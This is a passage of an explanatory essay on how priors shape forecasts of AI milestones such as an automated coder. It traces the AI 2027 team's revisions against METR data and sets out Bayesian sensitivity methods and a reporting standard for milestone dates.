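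The case for the 10% therefore rests on arguments. One is that AI systems better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. titotal pointed out that the forecasters expressed doubts about this in their original text, since METR scores success on each task and not success relative to people. Another is that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, because long projects all need the same planning and error correction. titotal expected the opposite for AI systems, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects. A third argument was that companies now release AI systems sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make past growth look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

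Both sides agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for this particular curve. After considering the criticism, the forecasters said they should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than their original 45%. They changed their prior because they had thought more about the arguments, not because of new measurements.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 points, each with three parameters. One was the shrinking-doublings curve, with a best fit of 8.4% per doubling, and the other a gentler quadratic. By eye, they fit equally well. Around 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves, each with a story about which points to trust, put a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The forecasters said that they liked this part of the critique.

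Some of the original forecast's speed came from a coding mistake rather than from data or priors. titotal noticed that the model implied implausibly slow research in 2022, and the forecasters traced this to an error in how the code handled AI speeding up research. Fixing it delayed Lifland's median by about nine months. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, and a few by the forecasters themselves, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029.

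titotal preferred METR's plain exponential, given so few points. That choice also amounts to a strong prior on shape, and recently it has been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked numbers from March 2025 for what a continuation of the trend would mean by the end of 2026, and found that AI systems had progressed faster.

### A revision in rate, and what the shape contributed

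In December 2025, the same team published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which connects time horizons to effective compute, allows the growth of compute to slow, and includes the effect of AI systems on research. It keeps superexponential growth as the central case. Its main milestone is an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model did. The team attributed more of that shift to modelling changes than to new evidence. The main change was a smaller speed-up from partly automated research.

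AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back towards earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo lowered his current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5, because METR's new suite showed a faster trend and new AI systems had stayed on it. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

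A rough calculation to separate these changes starts from METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was about 42 minutes in late November 2025. It assumes that each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, Lifland's central setting, and ignores changes in compute and research speed.

| Doubling time now | Horizon required | Shape | Months from November 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | Each doubling 8% shorter | 46 | Sep 2029 |
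| 4 months | 3 years | Each doubling 8% shorter | 33 | Aug 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | Each doubling 8% shorter | 31 | Jun 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | Constant doublings | 46 | Sep 2029 |

The first and third rows come close to Kokotajlo's published medians. The faster doubling time accounts for about 12 months of the change, and the lower requirement accounts for two or three. Assuming a constant doubling time would cancel the entire revision. Kokotajlo could defend the new doubling time with measurements, but the 8%, which was equally important, was still a judgement.

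### One framework, three forecasters

By August 2026, three members of the team were using the same model with their own settings and then adjusting the results by judgement. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 |
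| Eli Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10th percentiles are five months apart, their medians 26 months and their 90th percentiles 40 years. They had access to the same public measurements, so nearly all of their disagreement comes from priors, including judgements about what the model omits. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's probabilities of an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, were too high, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. These adjustments restore some of the probability of a long slowdown, which the model's equations leave out.

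The team had also looked for a measure on which shape would matter less. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had suggested that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine an important parameter, and that estimates of uplift, the speed-up people get from AI, might work better. In August, the AI Futures Project began to give the most weight to uplift in coding. The simplest version of its method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

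Because there are so few doublings, shortening each by 8% brings the date forward by less than three months, compared with 15 months in the time-horizon calculation. But nobody knows today's uplift well. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 but probably underestimated it, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027. The doubling time comes from only two staff surveys, one of them of heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. The surveys implied a doubling time of about 2 months, or 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong AI system. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

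Methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The team admitted that it might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland had seen the result of the simple uplift calculation before setting some of the parameters. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same people supplied the priors for all three methods.

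Another of the team's checks takes the shape of the curve from the original scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this figure to 75%. By August the range was 70–90%. Kokotajlo calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would lead to an automated coder in mid-2027. But this calculation keeps the scenario's accelerating curve and only stretches it in time, and progress at 75% of the pace so far does not show that the steep part is coming.

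### November 2026: a surprise and a different milestone

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

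This is a clear prior-data conflict, and the team responded in part by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it relies entirely on the extreme tail of the old prior, where the parameter guesses had been tested least. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the remaining simulations.

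A simpler method extended the recent rate of progress without further acceleration and gave July or September 2027. For a milestone this close, the choice of curve shape changes the forecast by five to seven months, so most of the November revision comes from the new estimate of the rate. That estimate is uncertain. METR noted that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

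The November milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is also harder to reach than August's automated coder, because it can replace a company's research staff as well as its programmers. Comparing the two headlines therefore understates how much Lifland's forecast changed. In August he expected an automated coder in 2030, and in November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo's comparable August forecast was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The table below separates the sources of all four revisions.

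| Revision | Evidence | Priors and modelling | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025: 3–5 years later | Smaller effect | Less speed-up from partly automated research | Automated coder replaces the slightly harder superhuman coder |
| April 2026: about 1.5 years earlier | Faster trend on METR's new suite; new AI systems | Kokotajlo's required horizon cut from 3 years to 1 | Same milestone |
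| August 2026: slightly earlier | Staff surveys and revenue | New methods and the weights given to them | Forecasts now explicitly assume no deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Old simulations filtered to match it | Headline moves to a harder milestone |

The same evidence led others to later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned that small differences in acceleration can greatly change the timing. For milestones further ahead, the shape of the curve again matters most. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR had measured only how far AI speeds up AI research.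 People who expect later dates usually think progress beyond that point will depend on outside limits, such as how quickly companies can collect data in other fields, and METR's assessment provides no evidence about those limits.

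## Testing and reporting how far a forecast depends on its prior

If a forecaster reports a single date from a single prior, readers cannot judge how much of the answer comes from the data. Forecasters can measure this in several ways, from rerunning the forecast with a different prior to calculating the most extreme answers that a class of priors allows.

### Refitting under named priors

The most direct test is to change the prior and refit the model. Depaoli, Winter and Visser (2020), in *The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics*, recommend that analysts choose the main prior in advance, fit the model, then refit it with a set of competing priors and report all the results together. The main prior stays the same, because changing it in response to the comparison would be like inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results. Analysts can, however, use what they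 learned to set the prior for the next dataset.

Here is the test for the tight prior in the six-system example, with the milestone 10 doublings from the middle of the series.

| Change to the tight prior | Posterior mean (doublings per year) | Median years to milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None (centre 1.71, SD 0.4) | 2.24 | 4.5 |
| Centre 2.11, a doubling every 5.7 months | 2.52 | 4.0 |
| Centre 1.31, a doubling every 9.2 months | 1.97 | 5.1 |
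| SD doubled to 0.8 | 2.81 | 3.6 |
| SD halved to 0.2 | 1.88 | 5.3 |
| Student-t tails, four degrees of freedom | 2.54 | 4.0 |

In the teaching slides *Bayes* (2023), van de Schoot and Depaoli measure the effect of changing a prior as a percentage change in the estimate. In their worked example, moving a prior's centre from 21.37 to 41.37 raises the estimate by 2%, from 22.97 to 23.42. Moving the tight prior's centre from 1.31 to 2.11 raises the posterior mean by 28%.

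A prior can have a large effect without being a mistake, and Depaoli and colleagues consider it useful to learn that a conclusion depends on a particular theory, provided the analyst says so. The test covers only the priors that someone thinks to try, and nobody can try them all. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, describes a fairly simple analysis of film ratings whose priors had 27 settings. Trying three values of each setting in every combination would require fitting the model 7.6 trillion times. Kruschke therefore advises analysts to choose changes to the prior that matter in theory or that would answer a reasonable sceptic.

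### Searching for the tipping point

In a tipping-point search, the forecaster picks a year that matters for some decision and finds the prior that would move the median date past it. Readers can then decide whether they believe that prior.

*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. One of Good's examples from 1950 concerned extrasensory perception. Correctly guessing three random digits in a row is 1,000 times as probable if the person has the ability as it is by chance. Anyone who put the prior odds of the ability below 1 in 1,000 can therefore still think it unlikely after seeing the result, and believers and sceptics can argue about whether the prior odds should be that low instead of about the experiment.

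For a milestone D doublings away, a median of Y years requires a posterior mean of g* = D/Y. With normal priors, Held and colleagues' reversed equations give the prior centre that produces it:

g₀ = [g* × (P_prior + P_data) − P_data × ĝ] / P_prior

The forecaster can instead keep the prior's centre fixed and solve for its width. The prior then needs a weight of w = (ĝ − g*) / (ĝ − g₀), which it has when its precision is P_prior = P_data × w / (1 − w). Other kinds of prior have no formula, so the forecaster tries different values until the median crosses the chosen year.

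| To move the median past | With the centre at 1.71, the SD must be below | With the SD at 0.4, the central doubling time must be longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.4 | 3.6 months |
| 4 years | 0.55 | 5.8 months |
| 5 years | 0.27 | 8.8 months |
| 6 years | No SD is small enough | 13.7 months |

According to the second row, someone who centres a prior on METR's seven-month doubling time will get a median forecast of more than four years if the prior's 90% range is narrower than 4.6 to 15 months. For a median of more than five years, the range must be narrower than 5.6 to 9.5 months. Under a prior that narrow, a slope as surprising as the six systems' would have had less than a 1% chance, which is a reason to doubt the prior.

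The same calculation can be applied to the real trend since 2023, which is 2.8 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.29. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the flat prior gave a date of August 2027 for a 160-hour horizon. A prior centred on 1.71 doublings a year would push that date into 2028 only if its standard deviation were below about 0.34. The tight prior gives a date in early December 2027, just before the cutoff. Most of the priors that people actually hold therefore give the same answer to whether the milestone comes before 2028.

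The search changes one setting at a time, so a smaller change to two settings at once might also tip the result. The search also does not show how plausible the tipping prior is; judging that requires outside evidence.

### Bounds over a whole class of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the list of named priors with an infinite class and calculates the highest and lowest answers any member gives. *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 1994) defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) lists Berger's criteria for a good class. It should be easy to specify, interpret and compute, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and extendable to problems with more unknowns.

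A common choice is the ε-contamination class:

prior = (1 − ε) × base prior + ε × contamination

The forecaster trusts the base prior except for a share ε of the probability, which can follow any distribution in a chosen class. Berger and Berliner studied the range of posterior probabilities under such classes, including one that allows any distribution and one that allows only symmetric distributions with a single peak.

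Take the chance that the milestone comes within four years, which requires a growth rate above 2.5. Under the tight prior, this chance is 22%. Now let 10% of the prior go anywhere. The contamination that raises the chance most is a spike on the best-fitting growth rate above 2.5, which gives

highest chance = [(1 − ε) × m × 0.22 + ε × L] / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × L]

Here m = 0.032 is the probability density that the tight prior gave to the fitted slope, and L = 0.668 is the highest likelihood of any growth rate above 2.5. With ε = 0.1, the result is 77%. A similar calculation with the spike at 2.5 gives a lowest chance of 13%.

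| Class of priors | Chance of the milestone within four years |
|---|---|
| Tight prior only | 22% |
| Density at each growth rate between one and two times the tight prior's, then rescaled | 12% to 36% |
| 10% contamination, symmetric around 1.71 with a single peak | 19% to 50% |
| 10% contamination, any shape | 13% to 77% |
| Same 5th and 95th percentiles as the tight prior, any shape | 0% to 99% |

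People usually describe a prior with a range, such as "doubling times between 5 and 11 months, with 90% confidence." The last row shows that if the shape of the prior is left open, the answer can be almost anything, even though the range sounds precise. Pericchi notes that classes of priors based on quantiles suit the way experts express their beliefs but include very wild priors.

The bounds also widen when the prior and the data disagree, as Pericchi observes for classes built around a base prior. If the six systems' slope had been 1.71, the fourth row would range only from about 1% to 6%.

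The widest bounds are hard to take seriously because the worst-case priors behind them depend on the data. The 77% comes from a prior with a spike at exactly 3.43 doublings a year, which nobody could have chosen before seeing the data. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, trace the fragility of such bounds to this dependence, and add that some priors in the class may make the observed data extremely improbable. Classes of smooth, single-peaked priors reduce the problem. According to Williamson and Goldstein (2015), in *Posterior Belief Assessment*, researchers now rarely pursue worst-case bounds because they are often too hard to compute for more complicated statistical models.

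### Power-scaling

Power-scaling takes less computation, because it needs only one fit. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1 and checks how the posterior changes. A power below 1 weakens that component, and a power above 1 strengthens it. Raising a normal prior to the power α divides its standard deviation by √α, so α = 0.5 widens the tight prior's standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.57 doublings a year, and α = 2 narrows it to 0.28.

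Bayesian software usually represents the posterior as several thousand draws, each a possible value of the growth rate. Power-scaling keeps the draws and changes how much each one counts:

weight of a draw when scaling the prior = p(g)^(α − 1)

weight of a draw when scaling the likelihood = p(data | g)^(α − 1)

At α = 0.5, a draw at 3.0 doublings a year counts about 13 times as much as a draw at the tight prior's centre. The weighted draws then have the same median the forecaster would have got by refitting.

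| Component scaled | Power | Posterior mean (doublings per year) | Median years | 90% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.24 | 4.5 | 3.6 to 5.9 |
| Prior | 0.5 | 2.52 | 4.0 | 3.1 to 5.4 |
| Prior | 2 | 2.02 | 4.9 | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Likelihood | 0.5 | 2.02 | 4.9 | 3.8 to 7.0 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 2.52 | 4.0 | 3.3 to 4.9 |

With normal distributions, weakening the prior and strengthening the likelihood by the same factor produce the same median, because the median depends on the two precisions only through their ratio. The interval is wider after weakening the prior, which removes information, than after strengthening the likelihood, which adds it. Doubling the likelihood's power is like adding six more systems with the same release dates and the same slope.

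Kallioinen and colleagues measure the change as a distance between the old and new posteriors per doubling of the power, and treat 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a bell curve, a distance of 0.05 corresponds to moving the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations or changing the standard deviation by about 30%. Near α = 1, doubling the tight prior's power moves the mean by 0.77 posterior standard deviations, far above the threshold. Doubling the loose prior's power moves it by 0.35, so that prior would probably trigger a warning too.

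The diagnosis depends on which component the posterior responds to:

| Sensitive to the prior? | Sensitive to the likelihood? | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data determine the answer |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Little or not at all | The data are weak compared with the prior |

The tight prior shows the second pattern. Strengthening the prior moves the median forecast for the milestone later, and strengthening the likelihood moves it earlier, so the two lines on a graph of the median against the power cross in an X.

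When the prior on curvature has a standard deviation of 0.5 and there are data on six systems, the posterior for curvature depends mostly on the prior. Squaring the prior narrows the posterior by 28%, while squaring the likelihood narrows it by only 3%. In a similar case with real data, Moss's singularity date barely moved from its prior.

How a forecaster should respond to a warning depends on whether the prior was meant to be informative. In one of Kallioinen and colleagues' examples, a regression predicts body fat from 13 measurements such as height and waist size. All the measurements had the same prior, which looked harmless but was far too narrow for wrist size, because wrists vary so little between people. Rescaling the priors changed the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86 and removed the warning. By contrast, a forecaster who chose the tight prior did so on purpose. Kallioinen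 and colleagues say that changing such a prior after the test may be inappropriate, and warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear.

The method changes a normal prior's width but cannot shift its centre, so it reveals a badly centred prior only when the data disagree with it. If the six systems' slope had matched the tight prior exactly, scaling the prior would have left the median date at 5.8 years and changed the posterior's spread by about a quarter. That change is close to the threshold, so the method might give no warning even though the prior supplies 69% of the answer.

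A flat prior always passes the test, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant. But whether a prior is flat depends on which parameter the software samples. A prior that is flat in doubling time passes automatically if the software samples doubling times. If it samples the growth rate g instead, the same prior has a density proportional to 1/g². Raising that density to the power 1/2 gives 1/g, which is the prior flat in the logarithm of g, and the posterior mean moves from 3.2 to 3.3 doublings a year.

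Reweighting works well only for small changes in power. If the new posterior is much wider than the old one, a handful of draws in the tail get nearly all the weight. For the tight prior, the weights have infinite variance once the power falls below about 0.28, so the forecaster has to refit the model to get the flat-prior result. Kallioinen and colleagues use a version of the method that smooths the largest weights and warns when they are unreliable.

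In a hierarchical model, the forecaster should scale only the top-level priors, such as those on the typical growth rate μ and the spread τ between benchmarks. Scaling the likelihood is then like testing more AI systems on each benchmark, rather than adding the benchmarks needed to estimate τ.

### What published guidelines require

The fifth of the six steps in Kruschke's guidelines is to report sensitivity to the prior. If the prior is meant to be vague, the analyst should show that other vague priors give similar results. If it is informed by earlier research, the analyst should show the result from a vague prior or from a range of differently informed ones, and if it is a default, vary its settings. Earlier steps include justifying the prior and doing a prior predictive check, and the last is to provide data and code that other people can run.

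The WAMBS checklist ("when to Worry and how to Avoid the Misuse of Bayesian ..."), which Depaoli and van de Schoot published in 2017, covers similar ground. *WAMBS R Tutorial (using brms)*, by Smeets, van de Schoot and colleagues, phrases the checklist's ten points as questions. The first is whether the analyst understands the priors. Later ones are whether the prior has a notable effect compared with a non-informative one, and whether the results are stable in a sensitivity analysis. Most of the rest concern whether the software has produced enough reliable draws. A second version adds a sensitivity analysis of the likelihood, which for a capability trend means trying other curve shapes.

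Compliance is poor even in fields that have had such checklists for years. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles, of which 56% did not give the settings of their priors and 88% did not test sensitivity to them. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* reviewed 37 trials that borrow data from outside the trial, where the prior matters most. Of these, 57% specified the prior and 30% reported a sensitivity analysis. Regulators may improve compliance. The US FDA's 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, has separate sections on measuring the prior's influence, on sensitivity analyses and on reporting.

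AI forecasting has no equivalent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for independent experts to stress-test influential forecasting models, including with "transparent sensitivity analyses". Three forecasts from earlier sections show how far current practice is from the guidelines.

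The AI 2027 timelines model (2025) was open to scrutiny. The forecasters gave their priors on doubling times as 80% ranges, showed separate settings for each main forecaster and explained their reasons. Outsiders could also change the inputs and rerun the forecast. But the model fixed the shrinkage of each doubling at 10%, so its uncertainty ranges left out uncertainty about one of the most influential assumptions. Under Kruschke's fifth step, the forecasters would have reported a table of results for shrinkages of 5%, 10% and 15%.

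**Moss's refit of METR's data (2026)** compared four curve shapes, a check included in the second version of WAMBS, but did not vary the priors. Power-scaling could have shown which parameters depended on their priors, with little extra work because it reuses the existing draws.

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was a judgement rather than a formal Bayesian analysis. It still met part of the standard, because Cotra gave the figure from the long-run trend, the adjusted median and a range. But it didn't show readers how much the forecast depended on the choice of growth rate. Results under other growth rates came only in March, after the forecast had started to look too low.

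### A reporting standard for milestone dates

General guidelines don't say what to do about problems specific to milestone dates, such as priors that look different in doubling times and growth rates, or evidence that overlaps with the trend. A forecast of a milestone date should report:

- the prior as a formula and as a range of doubling times in months
- where the prior comes from, and any AI systems or measurements that also appear in the data
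- the dates the prior implies on its own, including the chance of never reaching the milestone
- the result with a flat prior, and what the prior is flat in
- the result under each available source of prior
- the prior's weight
- the result under other curve shapes, with the prior on the growth rate held fixed

The first table below does this for the six-system example with a straight trend. Growth rates are in doublings per year, and waits are in years from the middle of the series. For non-normal priors, the weight is how far the posterior mean lies from the fitted slope towards the prior's median.

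| Prior on the growth rate | Doubling time, 90% range | Wait from the prior alone | Prior weight | Wait after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in growth rate | None | None | 0% | 2.9 (2.3 to 4.1) |
| Loose: Normal, mean 1.71, SD 1.2 | 3.3 months to never | 5.8 (2.7 to never) | 20% | 3.2 (2.5 to 4.5) |
| Tight: Normal, mean 1.71, SD 0.4 | 5 to 11 months | 5.8 (4.2 to 9.5) | 69% | 4.5 (3.6 to 5.9) |
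| Robust mixture: 80% tight, 20% Normal with mean 1.71, SD 2 | 3.9 to 34 months | 5.8 (3.3 to 29) | 38% | 3.8 (2.5 to 5.5) |
| Compute and algorithms: log-normal, median 1.71, log SD 0.36 | 3.9 to 13 months | 5.8 (3.2 to 11) | 34% | 3.5 (2.6 to 5.1) |
| Other technologies: log-normal, median 0.10, log SD 0.86 | 2.4 to 41 years | 100 (24 to 410) | 23% | 3.7 (2.6 to 6.8) |
| Four AI benchmarks: Normal, mean 2.25, SD 0.50 | 3.9 to 8.4 months | 4.4 (3.3 to 7.0) | 59% | 3.7 (3.0 to 4.8) |

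Before the data are included, the loose, tight, mixture and compute priors all imply a wait of 5.8 years. Afterwards, their forecasts range from 3.2 to 4.5 years. The differences come entirely from how confident each prior is and the shape of its tails, and a forecaster who reports only a central doubling time omits both. Even the prior from other technologies, which implies a wait of a century on its own, leads to an ordinary forecast once the data are included.

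The six systems are invented, so none of these priors uses their data twice. A real forecast based on METR's recent systems would need more care in the entry for sources, because METR's long-run rate is both the centre of the tight prior and one of the four benchmark series. Both priors would overlap with the new data unless the forecaster removed the shared systems. The benchmark row also treats the four series as independent, which makes its prior somewhat too narrow.

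The second table varies the shape by changing only the curvature c, and keeps the growth rate in the middle of the series at its posterior median.

| Prior | Accelerating (c = 0.5) | Straight | Slowing slightly (c = −0.1) | Slowing (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | Never |
| Compute and algorithms | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | Never |
| Tight | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 | Never |

Choosing the flat prior instead of the tight one changes the forecast by about seven months if growth accelerates, and by nearly three years if it slows slightly. A single table that changed both the prior and the shape of the growth curve would hide this difference.

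### Objections to reporting many priors

A table of seven forecasts, like the one above, shows what each answer assumes. Someone who prefers 4.5 years has to defend a 90% range of 5 to 11 months for the doubling time, and others can check that range against the evidence. Readers could still pick the answer they like, but publishing only one row would leave that choice to the forecaster, who may also have a favourite answer. Held and colleagues report a similar dispute about running Bayes' rule backwards. Some statisticians regard it as cheating because it lets people choose a prior to get the conclusion they want, while others reply that the method doesn't force anyone to do so.

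The forecaster should still name one row as the main forecast before fitting the trend. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends giving each prior's form, values and rationale in enough detail for replication, and van de Schoot and Depaoli advise keeping a log of every decision. A dated log makes it much harder to switch the main forecast to a different row after seeing the data.

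A deeper objection is that a range of forecasts is not a probability. The medians above run from 2.9 to 4.5 years, but this doesn't mean the milestone is likely to fall between them, and adding an eccentric prior would widen the range without any new evidence. Williamson and Goldstein point out that sensitivity analysis has no formal rule for turning its results into a final judgement and no way to show that it has covered every reasonable alternative. Pericchi describes two ways to read a set of priors: either each prior must be believable by itself, or only the set as a whole matters, so that it is "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors". Each prior in a reporting table must be believable by itself, while the worst-case spikes in robust bounds need only belong to a set that is reasonable as a whole.

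A decision-maker who needs one probability can average over the priors with stated weights. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weights to the tight prior and to the priors from compute, other technologies and AI benchmarks. Bayes' rule updates these weights according to how well each prior predicted the slope of 3.43. The benchmark prior's weight rises to 59% and the compute prior's to 30%, while the tight prior's falls to 11% and the other-technologies prior's to less than 0.1%. The combined forecast is 3.7 years, with a 90% interval of 2.9 to 5.1.

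The weights are also a prior, so they need the same testing. If the forecaster had started with 70% on the tight prior and 10% on each of the others, the combined forecast would have been 4.0 years. Kruschke recommends reporting how the conclusion changes over a range of starting probabilities. This is easy here because the data favour the benchmark prior over the tight one by a factor of about five, so a reader who began at ten to one for the tight prior ends at two to one.

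Williamson and Goldstein reject this kind of averaging for complex problems. They argue that assigning a probability to each alternative implies that one of the alternatives is true, when in any realistic problem the analyst already knows that none is. They object to the main prior too, arguing that analysts often hold no exact prior because a full distribution contains far more detail than anyone has beliefs about. Their example is an ocean model with so many linked assumptions that they doubt any expert could believe all of them.

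In Williamson and Goldstein's alternative, posterior belief assessment, the analyst starts with the analysis that best represents their current judgement. They repeat it under other assumptions that seem about as good and use all the results to estimate a few quantities of interest. The method uses expected values instead of a complete set of probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to say how likely each statistical model is to be true. Williamson and Goldstein show that, under their assumptions, the result is closer to the analyst's underlying beliefs than the original analysis was.

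The objection is weaker for a growth rate than for an ocean model, because there is one main unknown and most people who follow AI can say whether a doubling every two months would surprise them. They may be unable to choose between standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, but in the six-system example that choice changes the median by only about four months. The objection is much stronger for the shape of the curve, because small differences in curvature determine whether the milestone ever arrives and few people have a settled opinion about c. It is therefore more honest to show the results for each shape separately than to average them with weights nobody really believes.

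Past accuracy would be a better basis for weights than opinion. Sarma and colleagues find that the field still lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, so forecasters rarely have a record showing that one source of priors has worked better than another.
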